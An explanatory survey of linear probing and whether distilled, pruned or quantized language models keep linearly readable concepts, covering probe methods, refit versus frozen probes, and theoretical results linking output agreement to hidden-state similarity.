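# Linear probes as a test of whether compressed models keep human-interpretable concepts

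## Hidden states, linear probes and compressed models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. If a probe can tell French texts from other texts using only those numbers, the numbers encode the distinction in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers have used probes for about ten years to search networks for concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as a text's topic, a word's part of speech or the colour of a bird's crest.

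Large networks are expensive to run, so developers often compress them before deploying them. The compressed model may score almost as well as the original on standard benchmarks, but it may not carry the same concepts internally. This matters because some developers and auditors use probes as monitors, for example to flag a harmful request before the model answers it. One way to check whether a concept survives is to train a probe for it on the original model, compress the model, and see whether a probe for that concept still works.

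### Hidden states and outputs

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer then computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state. Researchers also call it an "activation", or an "embedding" when it comes from the last layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and most probes of language models take their hidden states from there. The length of the list is the network's width. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used models with widths of 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120, and the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists a width of 7,168 for that 2026 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Single numbers in the list seldom match anything a person could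 name, so probing looks for patterns across all of them.

The network's output comes from the last hidden state. Write f(x) for that vector when the input is x. The network also holds a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as each token that could come next, and the dot product of the two is a score called a logit:

u_y(x) = f(x)ᵀg(y)

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

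p(y | x) = exp(u_y(x)) / Σ_y′ exp(u_y′(x))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Real vocabularies are much larger, and the teacher model in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) produces about 131,000 logits for each token.

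A probe borrows the same machinery and puts concept values where the network has tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give the exact definition for last-layer states. A concept counts as linearly encoded in f if there are weights W and biases b such that, for every input x and every value c of the concept,

p(c | x) = softmax(Wᵀf(x) + b)_c

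For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is in French, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and adds an offset. A positive total means "yes" and a negative total means "no". Geometrically, a flat boundary divides the space of hidden states, with the French texts on one side. The weights point at a right angle to this boundary, which is what people mean by a concept's direction.

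The definition requires an exact match on every input, which no experiment can check, so researchers instead measure recoverability, which is how well a linear probe predicts the concept on examples it was not trained on. A poor score does not prove that the concept is absent. Nielsen and colleagues point out that such linear structure is common but not universal, and a network could represent a concept in a curved arrangement that no flat boundary separates.

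### A probing experiment, step by step

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks, without changing the networks, and measured how well each classifier predicted what the image showed. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they listed.

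That improvement comes from a change in the form of the information, because no layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked. Similarly, the bytes of an image file hold the same information as the displayed picture, but a person can spot a lion quickly only in the picture. A linear probe therefore measures how far a network has arranged its hidden states so that a linear classifier can use the information in them, rather than how much information they hold.

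Alain and Bengio had good reasons to use a linear probe. The last step of a classification network is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe at an earlier layer shows how ready the hidden states already are for that step. Fitting one is also a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score can't be blamed on an unlucky run. Another reason, which has since become standard, is that a more flexible classifier might work out the concept itself from other information in the hidden state, so its success would partly reflect the classifier's own ability. Restricting the probe to a linear one sometimes makes almost no difference to the score. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that, on compressed models, a small neural network and a linear probe scored within 0.01 AUC of each other in all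 12 combinations of model and dataset. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, ran a probing experiment simple enough to serve as a template. Their original model was Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They probed for six concepts, including "is this French?".

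1. *Choose and label the concept.* They collected 2,000 French texts and 2,000 others from The Pile, a large public collection of text. With equal numbers of each, guessing gets 50%.
2. *Extract hidden states.* They ran each text through the model and recorded the hidden states at layer 12. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. *Pool over tokens.* A text of 300 tokens yields 300 vectors, and the classifier needs one. They took the average.
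4. *Fit the probe.* They trained a logistic regression, which is the formula above for a yes-or-no concept, on 80% of the texts. With vectors of length 1,024, that means 1,024 weights and one bias.
5. *Test on held-out data.* They scored the probe on the remaining 800 texts. It got 99.4% right.

Most of these steps involve a choice that could change the score. Averaging over the whole text suits a concept like French, which is present throughout. Tsatsos, who probed for harmful requests, averaged over only the last 8 tokens, while Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used only the final token. A part of speech belongs to a single word, so Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, kept a separate hidden state for each token. The layer matters too. Tsatsos tried every layer and picked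 one by its performance on the training examples, so that the test examples would not influence the choice.

Splitting the data into training and test sets takes the most care. The benchmark Tsatsos used pairs, for example, a harmless question about killing a Python process with a question about killing a person. If one question were in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could score higher because it had been trained on the same alarming words. Tsatsos therefore held out whole groups of prompts that shared alarming words.

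Even with a clean split, it can be unclear where a probe's score comes from. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline, such as its score on a control task, where the labels are random and any success comes from the probe itself.

### How developers compress a model

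*Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their starting point was that a teacher's probabilities contain more than its top answer. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot, and the student can learn from the difference. The usual training loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution p_T to the student's distribution p_S, averaged over inputs:

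L = E_x [ Σ_y p_T(y | x) · log( p_T(y | x) / p_S(y | x) ) ]

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. Hinton and colleagues also divided all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A higher T flattens the distribution and gives unlikely answers more influence on training. On a test set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

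Two features of this loss matter for concepts. It refers only to outputs, so nothing in it directly constrains the student's hidden states, although some developers add a second term that does. It also weights each answer by the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives an answer one chance in a million and the student gives it one in a billion. The log-probabilities differ by 6.9, a large gap, but the answer's term in the sum is only about 0.000007. (A loss on the logits themselves, the logit distance, would not shrink the gap in this way.)

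The Apertus developers gave 90% of the weight to the KL term and 10% to ordinary training on the correct next token. Other developers use the term distillation even when the student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1 distilled models, which Tsatsos tested, by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

*Pruning* removes parts of a model. In unstructured pruning, developers set to zero the individual weights that seem to matter least. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used two popular methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, to remove half the weights of models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. This leaves the network's shape unchanged, so the hidden states keep their length. Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads (the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens), or some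 of the network's width. Cutting the width shortens the hidden states. Structured pruning does more damage than unstructured pruning, and developers commonly repair it by distilling from the original model, as Nvidia did with its Minitron models.

*Quantization* keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Weights usually take up 16 bits each. At 4 bits, each stored weight can have only 16 different values, which a shared scale factor adjusts to the right range. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. Developers can round a finished model, which is called post-training quantization, or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it (*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). Some methods round the hidden states as well as the weights. The loss in performance is often very small. In tests by von Rad and colleagues,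 one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.22% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, compared with 61.38% for the original.

Developers also combine the methods. The recipe in *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) starts with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. It cuts down the model's structure, stores the result at 4 bits, and then trains it with a KL loss against the uncompressed original. To save storage, it keeps only the original's 100 highest logits for each prediction. If a probe fails on such a model, the failure alone does not show which of the three operations caused it.

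### Refit and frozen probes

"Does the probe still work?" can mean two things, and much of the disagreement about preserved concepts starts here.

In the refit test, the researcher extracts the compressed model's hidden states, trains a new probe on them with the same labelled examples, and compares its held-out score with that of the original model's probe. Sarkar and Deka ran this test on their student models. A refit probe for French scored 98.9% on a student only 128 numbers wide, half a percentage point below the score on the teacher model.

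The frozen test reuses the base model's probe without retraining it. Duan formally defines the test as training a probe on the base model's hidden states, applying it to the updated model's hidden states at the same layer, and comparing its scores for the two models on the same held-out examples. This test is relevant to a company that quantizes a model to save money, since it may well keep using the old probe as a monitor and need to know whether it still works. A probe with 1,024 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 128 numbers, so only the refit test is possible for a student of a different width, unless someone first builds a translation between the two spaces.

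A frozen probe can fail on a compressed model even when a refit probe succeeds. Suppose the original network places French texts near the point (1, 0) and all others near (−1, 0), while the compressed network places them near (0, 1) and (0, −1). The frozen probe uses the first coordinate, which is now close to zero for every text, so it can't reliably identify the French ones. A refit probe uses the second coordinate and classifies every text correctly. More generally, in any number of dimensions, if the compressed model's hidden states are f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A, then a refit probe with weights W′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀW gives exactly the old predictions, because W′ᵀf′(x) = WᵀA⁻¹A f(x) = Wᵀf(x). The frozen probe computes WᵀA f(x) instead, so its predictions may change.

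To compare results across concepts it helps to have a single number. The retained fraction is the compressed model's probe accuracy above chance, divided by the original model's accuracy above chance:

retained fraction = (compressed − chance) / (original − chance)

Subtracting chance can greatly change how much ability a compressed model appears to retain. Von Rad and colleagues report benchmark retention as a plain ratio of scores. Under one aggressive form of pruning, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.38% to 27.57% on MMLU, a ratio of 0.45. But guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and subtracting that from both scores gives a retained fraction of 0.07. For the French probe on the narrow student, the fraction is 48.9 / 49.4, or 0.99. The fraction becomes erratic when the original probe barely beats guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Duan avoided a similar problem by counting only cases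 where the original probe reached an AUC of at least 0.75.

In a hypothetical case, chance accuracy is 50% and a probe for a concept scores 90% on the original model. After compression, a refit probe scores 80% and the frozen probe 60% on the same texts. The retained fraction of above-chance accuracy is 30/40, or 0.75, for the refit probe and 10/40, or 0.25, for the frozen probe. There is no agreed pass mark, but an auditor who required at least half would pass the model on the refit probe and fail it on the frozen probe.

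Gaps of this kind occur in practice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports one in a model that was trained further on coding tasks, which is not compression but raises the same problem. A probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refit at each stage fell only to 0.792. According to the paper, the two scores show that the old probe fits the later model less well, but not how much of the change is lost information and how much is information now encoded in a different direction.

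### Three views and four questions

One view is that a compressed model that performs well keeps its concepts, since it could hardly keep giving the right outputs without the internal distinctions they depend on. A second view is that matching a teacher's outputs does not guarantee keeping the teacher's concepts, because hidden states arranged very differently can produce almost the same probabilities. A third view is that probe scores are not enough to decide either way, because a probe can succeed on a concept the model never uses and fail on one the model holds in a form no linear classifier can read.

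They disagree about whether experiments show that distilled students lose concepts, and about whether a concept must keep its direction in the hidden states or only be recoverable by a refit probe. They also disagree about whether broad concepts such as French survive while many finer features disappear, and whether the model still uses the concepts that survive compression.

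## The case that a compressed model which performs well keeps its concepts

To predict "are" rather than "is" in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table," a language model needs some information in its hidden states that "keys" is plural. The same is true of any concept that improves predictions, because a model without it would predict worse. So if a developer compresses a model and its predictions stay about as good, the concepts behind those predictions must have survived.

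Compression may even strengthen the argument. In a large network with spare capacity, a probe might detect information that is in the hidden states by accident and doesn't affect the output. A smaller network has less room for such information, so if a probe still works there, the concept is more likely to be one the model needs.

This argument is only about what information a model keeps, though, so supporters of the view also need a reason to expect that models which predict well represent concepts linearly.

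### Pruned BERT models

Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, ran an early test on BERT, a Google language model that learns by predicting missing words. They removed between 10% and 90% of its weights, starting with those closest to zero, and continued training to recover performance. Then they fine-tuned each pruned model on five language tasks. Removing 40% of the weights raised the loss on missing words only from 1.82 to 1.93 and lowered average task accuracy from 87.2% to 86.7%. Removing 90% raised the loss to 5.83 and lowered accuracy to 73.4%.

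Pruning the first 30–40% of the weights did no harm. Beyond that, accuracy on each task fell roughly linearly as the loss rose, but at different rates. Pruning another 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by one point on a duplicate-question task and by ten points on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The contrast is sharper after accounting for chance. Calling every CoLA sentence grammatical scores 69.1%, so when 60% pruning lowers accuracy from 79.1% to 75.9%, the model's retained fraction of its lead over that baseline is only 0.68.

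These results fit the view but don't test it directly. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned all the remaining weights on each task, so a pruned model could have relearned a lost concept from the task's labels. A probe on fixed hidden states rules out this relearning.

### The rediscovery hypothesis

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, used probes to test the hypothesis that language models which predict well have learned on their own the structures that linguists describe by hand. The rival explanation was that probes succeed because the models have far more weights than they need. If so, pruning the surplus weights should lower the probe scores.

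They pruned with a procedure from the "lottery ticket" work of Frankle and Carbin (2019):

1. Give the network random starting weights.
2. Train it.
3. Remove a percentage of the weights, choosing the smallest.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 to prune further, then train the final network fully.

Because of the reset, the pruned network keeps no trained weights and has to learn the language again with fewer connections. The experiment therefore shows whether a smaller network that predicts well learns the same concepts. Most developers compress a finished model instead, and whether that preserves its concepts is a slightly different question.

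Nikoulina and colleagues pruned three models. CoVe is a two-layer recurrent network trained to translate English into German. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and they trained a small six-layer version. SGNS, also known as word2vec, gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They pruned CoVe and SGNS in repeated rounds, but pruned RoBERTa only once at each level to save time.

For CoVe and RoBERTa they trained two kinds of probe. Edge probes are lightweight classifiers that label a word or a span of words with its part of speech, its type of named entity (such as a person or place) or its type of constituent (such as a verb phrase). The structural probe looks for a linear transformation B of the hidden states h under which squared distance matches the number of steps between two words in the sentence's parse tree:

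‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j

On the unpruned RoBERTa, the edge probes scored 0.951 for part of speech, 0.932 for named entities and 0.808 for constituents, and the structural probe recovered 71.9% of the links in the parse trees. The corresponding figures for CoVe were 0.936, 0.921, 0.808 and 72.6%. SGNS needed no trained probe. Its word similarities correlated at 0.716 with human ratings, and it solved 33.2% of analogies such as "king is to man as queen is to woman".

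Pruning about 60% of the weights, or about 80% in SGNS, did not raise the loss much. In most cases, probe scores fell as the loss rose, slowly for part of speech and steeply for constituents. CoVe's scores for part of speech and named entities barely fell, but its hidden states include pretrained word vectors that the experimenters did not prune, and those vectors alone do well on both tasks.

Probe accuracy fell most for rare words. This could mean that pruning damages the hidden states of rare words in particular, or that it damages those of all words and the probe has too few labelled examples of rare ones to compensate. To separate the two explanations, Nikoulina and colleagues compared words that were rare in the model's training text but common in the probe's with words that were common in the model's but rare in the probe's. Up to 40% pruning, accuracy stayed nearly constant for the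 first group but fell for the second. This suggests that pruning degraded the hidden states of all words and that the probe compensated where it had enough labels. A probe refit on plenty of labelled examples can therefore hide some of the damage from compression.

### What removing a concept costs

Nikoulina and colleagues also tried to prove the hypothesis by showing that a model without a linguistic property must predict worse. Their argument uses entropy, written H, which measures the information in something. Let W be a sentence and T an annotation of it, such as its part-of-speech tags. The tags follow from the sentence, so they contain part of its information. The share is

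ρ = H[T] / H[W]

Now take a hidden state x̃ that contains no information about T. Both T and x̃ come from the sentence and they share nothing, so together they can't hold more than the sentence does:

H[T] + H[x̃] ≤ H[W], and therefore H[x̃] ≤ (1 − ρ) · H[W]

What x̃ reveals about the word to be predicted can't exceed what x̃ contains. If the original hidden state x revealed an amount σ · H[W] about that word, then removing T costs at least

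(ρ + σ − 1) · H[W]

This loss of information shows up, approximately, as a rise in the model's prediction loss. The more strongly a property depends on the text, the larger ρ is and the more removing the property raises the prediction loss.

The bound is useful only when ρ + σ exceeds 1, which it doesn't for real sentences. A hidden state can't contain more information about a word than the word's entropy. If a 20-word sentence holds about 120 bits and a single word about 10, then σ is at most 0.08, and ρ would have to be above 0.92. Nikoulina and colleagues measured values of ρ between 0.17 and 0.43. At those values the lower bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the case depends on their experiments.

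In the clearest of these experiments, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last layer, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then retrained only BERT's output layer and measured the loss.

| Property removed | Number of tags | ρ | Rise in BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
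| Named entities | 66 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 17 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 50 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Part of speech, second corpus | 48 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The order is as predicted. The number of tags alone doesn't explain it, since named entities have the most tags but removing them did the least harm. SGNS gave the same order. Another removal method, which trains the model from the start to hide the property, was less informative because BERT's loss rose by 6.16 for both named entities and part of speech. Nikoulina and colleagues attribute this to training that settled on a poor solution.

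None of this applies to a concept that the loss doesn't depend on. Suppose an image classifier has to tell apart bird species that differ in both crest colour and beak shape. A compressed version could drop crest colour and rely on beak shape with no loss of accuracy. So good performance is a reason to expect a concept to survive only if the concept improves predictions beyond everything else the model has kept. In an experiment that Nikoulina and colleagues cite, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that removing part of speech or named entities from BERT made its word predictions worse, but removing constituent boundaries did not. That may be part of why constituent labels faded so quickly under pruning, although Nikoulina and colleagues think that such labels are harder and need a larger model.

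### The exception at low loss

Nikoulina and colleagues report that, in an exception to their main result, the link between loss and probe score disappeared among the CoVe models with the lowest loss. They fitted a straight line to the drop in score against the loss, and the slope did not differ significantly from zero for any of the four probes (p-values from 0.16 to 0.73).

They explain this by suggesting that the best CoVe models hold more information than the probe needs, so pruning can remove some of it and make the model slightly worse without changing the probe's score. They checked this for constituents with a stricter measure, which also counts how much effort the probe needs to reach its score, and the flat range was even wider, with losses from 1.9 to 2.5. Over the full range of models, lower loss still went with better probe results, so they don't regard the exception as a refutation.

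This seems right, since the scores in the flat range were high. But developers rarely accept a large rise in loss, so practical compression takes place in that same range, where the loss gives little indication of which of two compressed models has kept more of a concept. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found something similar in larger and newer models. Across 32 uncompressed models of up to 8 billion parameters, syntax-probe scores did not explain results on BLiMP, a test in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

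A further experiment with CoVe fits the view less well. Nikoulina and colleagues added a second training goal that pushed the similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring words towards random values. Structural-probe scores then fell much faster than under pruning, and some models had a nearly optimal loss but only a mediocre probe score. So a network can predict well even when a probe recovers less syntax from it. The researchers reply that ordinary training doesn't lead to such networks. They also point out that they scrambled the half of the translation model that processes English, while the loss came from the half that produces German, which may have repaired some of the damage. Their point about ordinary training is reasonable, but it makes the view a claim about what training tends to produce rather than what good predictions require.

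### Why the concepts might be linear

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, give a reason to expect ordinary training to produce linear concepts. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The researchers assume that a few underlying factors z, such as an object's size and position, generate each input, and that each class c is a bell-like cluster of factor values around its own central direction v_c, with tightness κ.

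With equally common classes, the true log-probability of class c is then κ⟨v_c, z⟩ plus a term that is the same for every class, where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. A network that minimizes cross-entropy perfectly has to reproduce these probabilities. Its logits are β⟨w_c, f(x)⟩, with f(x) the last hidden state, w_c the output weights and β a scale factor. Subtracting the equation for one class a from that for another class c removes the shared term:

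β⟨w_c − w_a, f(x)⟩ = κ⟨v_c − v_a, z⟩

If there are enough classes, pointing in enough different directions, these equations have only one solution, f(x) = Az for some matrix A. A linear probe can then read every factor from the hidden state.

The theorem relates a network to the world, but it also implies a relation between networks. If it holds for both an original and a compressed model, with invertible matrices A₁ and A₂, then f₂(x) = A₂A₁⁻¹f₁(x), so a linear probe refit on the compressed model loses no accuracy. Reizinger and colleagues credit Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) with proving the direct link between two trained models.

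In simulations, a linear map from the hidden states explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors when there were five factors, and 82.1% when there were 20. Networks trained to name the category of an object in computer-generated images also had hidden states from which factors that were not in the labels could be read. In one dataset, object size read from the hidden states had a correlation of 0.99 with true size, compared with 0.21 when read from the raw pixels. In real photographs, most of the properties that people had labelled were readable above chance, although a few, such as brightness, were also readable from the pixels.

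This makes it plausible that good models share many linearly readable concepts, including some that nobody trained them on. The support is weaker for compressed models, which Reizinger and colleagues didn't test. The theorem doesn't apply to a student with fewer hidden dimensions than there are factors. The proof also assumes that training minimizes the loss perfectly. A student whose probabilities are only close to its teacher's can have very different hidden states, which is the main argument of the opposing view.

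### Quantized and pruned language models since 2025

Recent probe results on quantized models mostly support this view. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, ran linear probes from FlashHolmes, a collection of nearly 200 datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, and list 14 representative scores for each model. On Llama-3.2-3B, two quantization methods, AWQ and SmoothQuant, changed 13 of the 14 scores by at most 0.004. But on Qwen2.5-3B, both methods lowered the score for the gender of a sentence's object from 0.482 to 0.402, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both lowered the score for gender agreement between a pronoun and its noun from 0.609 to 0.548.

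Oota and colleagues conclude that compression degrades discourse, syntax and morphology, and single out a third method, GPTQ. On the 3-billion-parameter models, one discourse score drops from about 0.80 to 0.433 with GPTQ. But all three GPTQ discourse scores are identical to three decimal places for Qwen and Llama, and seven other Qwen scores match those listed for a smaller model under SmoothQuant. This looks like a copying error, so the apparent drop is weak evidence until someone repeats the measurement.

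Hidden states can change even when probe scores stay stable. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier could identify whether a single hidden state came from the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version of a model, with nearly perfect accuracy from the first quantized layer onward. Quantization had shifted the hidden states in a consistent way, but the shift wasn't visible in the text the models wrote. A refit probe can adapt to such a shift.

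For pruning and related methods, the recent evidence comes mainly from models' answers rather than from probes. *Beyond Variance* (2026) examined a method that keeps only the directions along which a model's internal values vary most. General language modelling and grammar (measured by BLiMP) stayed reasonable, but recall of facts suffered badly. A method that chose directions by how strongly they affect predictions recovered a substantial part of what was lost. This fits the original argument that compression keeps a concept because the concept affects predictions. Grammar may also be an easy case, because it matters in nearly every sentence. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed results from 25 papers and found that language models generally do very well on BLiMP.

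Much then depends on how performance is measured. Perplexity, the usual summary of a language model's loss, is an average over all the words in a test text, so a concept that matters for only a few words can disappear without changing it much. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which pruning 25–30% of the weights clearly hurt knowledge-intensive tasks but barely changed perplexity. Multiple-choice exams can also mislead. Von Rad and colleagues found that after pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge benchmarks but only 40% of its score on reasoning.

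Compression can damage a model very unevenly, even within one task. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the model still performed well, but would have had no grounds to assume it had kept the concepts it needs for Swahili.

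## The case that matching a teacher's outputs does not secure its concepts

A developer could respond to the Swahili failure by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, across many languages and subjects. Finding almost no difference would not show that the compressed model had kept the original's concepts. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can have almost the same output probabilities while no linear map connects their hidden states. A linear probe may therefore read a concept easily from one model and fail on the other.

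The proof matters most for distillation, because it shows that KL divergence, the usual distillation loss, is too weak a measure of agreement to protect linear concepts. In a 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues worked out a stricter measure that does protect them, and calculated how little protection KL divergence provides.

### Identical outputs

Perfect agreement is the easy case. The theory covers any model that computes its logits as dot products f(x)ᵀg(y), where f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is the output vector of the label y (a token or a class). The teacher and the student must have the same labels and the same width m, but they can differ in depth and architecture. If they give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their hidden states must match up to a linear map:

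1. Pick a reference label y₀. The logit of any other label y minus the logit of y₀ equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same in both models: f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
2. Write this equation for m different labels, and collect the difference vectors as the columns of a matrix D for the teacher and D′ for the student. Then Dᵀf(x) = D′ᵀf′(x).
3. If D is invertible, f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ.

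This result is known as linear identifiability. It assumes a diversity condition, which is that the teacher's hidden states span all m dimensions and the differences between its output vectors do too. A model can only meet this condition if it has more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has far more, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of roughly a thousand.

M is invertible too, so a probe refit on the student can exactly reproduce the teacher's probe for every concept. Reizinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by assuming that a few underlying factors generate the data, but that assumption is unnecessary here.

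The diversity condition is essential. If some direction of the hidden state had no effect on any logit, a teacher could encode a concept along that direction, and a student with identical outputs could lack the concept.

### Nearly identical outputs

No real student matches its teacher exactly, and a small KL divergence between their outputs does not imply a small difference in hidden states, because KL gives unlikely labels almost no weight. If a student lowers the probability of 1,000 of its 50,000 tokens from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the total KL is only about 0.006. But those 1,000 logits have moved by 6.9 each, and since each logit is the dot product of a hidden state and an output vector, the hidden states or the output vectors must have changed too.

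In a toy example of how this can affect a concept, two models sort pictures into cats, lynxes, trucks and vans, each using a hidden state of two numbers. Each model gives all pictures with the same label the same hidden state, and the label's output vector points in the same direction as that state but is ρ times as long.

| Label | Teacher's hidden state | Student's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
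| Lynx | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Van | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With ρ = 10, both models assign "cat" a probability of 99.99% when shown a cat picture. They differ only on unlikely labels. The teacher gives "lynx" a probability of one in 22,000 and "truck" one in 485 million, and the student swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.00045. Doubling ρ to 20 lowers it to about 0.00000004 without changing any hidden state.

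A linear probe for the concept "animal" is always right on the teacher, whose two numbers add up to 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. In the student, cats and lynxes lie on opposite sides of the origin, with trucks and vans on the other two sides. No straight line separates the animals from the vehicles, and the best one gets only three of the four groups right. Logistic regression does no better than chance, because its loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. The student can still tell animals from vehicles, since it labels every picture correctly, and lacks only the arrangement that a linear probe needs.

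Nielsen and colleagues proved the general version in 2025. They construct a model whose output vectors all have the same length and whose hidden states each lie closest to the output vector of their most likely label. They then build a second model by shuffling the output vectors and moving the hidden states along with them. Each input keeps its most likely label, but the labels ranked just below it change. As the output vectors grow longer, the probabilities of all the other labels shrink toward zero and so does the KL divergence between the models, but the hidden states stay where they are. A corollary extends this to ordinary training on data with one correct label per input, where two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have hidden states that no linear map connects.

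To measure the mismatch, they used the mean canonical correlation, or mean CCA. This method finds the pair of directions, one in each model's hidden states, whose values correlate most strongly across inputs, then finds the next best pair among the remaining directions, and so on. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two models, and 0 if there is no linear relation. In the toy example it is 0.5, because the direction that separates cats and vans from lynxes and trucks has a correlation of 1 and the direction for "animal" has a correlation of 0.

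In a simulation of the construction, the KL divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude while the mean CCA stayed close to zero:

| Length of output vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

These models are artificial, and the theorem shows only that such pairs exist. Nielsen and colleagues give evidence that training can produce something similar. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks formed a cluster between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. The clusters were shuffled in the same way as in the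 proof, but the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so they were not close in the theorem's sense. Two dimensions are also very few for representing ten classes.

A further experiment suggests that the problem may be smaller in wider networks. On a synthetic classification task, networks with wider layers learned more similar hidden states, and the results varied less between training runs. This is mildly reassuring about large models, but less so about compressed ones, which are often narrower.

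### The logit distance

KL gives unlikely labels almost no weight, so one possible remedy is to weight all labels equally. The 2025 paper already proposed a distance based on how log-probabilities vary, but its guarantee was too loose for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. For two-dimensional hidden states, the guarantee is informative only if the distance is below 0.25, and the two models in the example were about 1.55 apart.

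The 2026 paper uses a simpler measure. Write u(x) for a model's list of logits on input x, shifted so that they average zero. (The shift removes the arbitrary constant that doesn't affect probabilities.) The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between the two lists:

d²_logit = E_x ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector. In the toy example, the logit distance grows from 14 at ρ = 10 to 28 at ρ = 20, while the KL divergence approaches zero.

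Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small logit distance forces a high mean CCA:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²_logit / (m · μ_m)

μ_m is the variance of the teacher's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. The bound depends on the logit distance relative to the spread of the teacher's logits. In the toy example with ρ = 10, μ_m is 100, and a student with a logit distance of 2 would have a mean CCA of at least 0.98. The scrambled student has a logit distance of 14, so its guaranteed minimum is 0.

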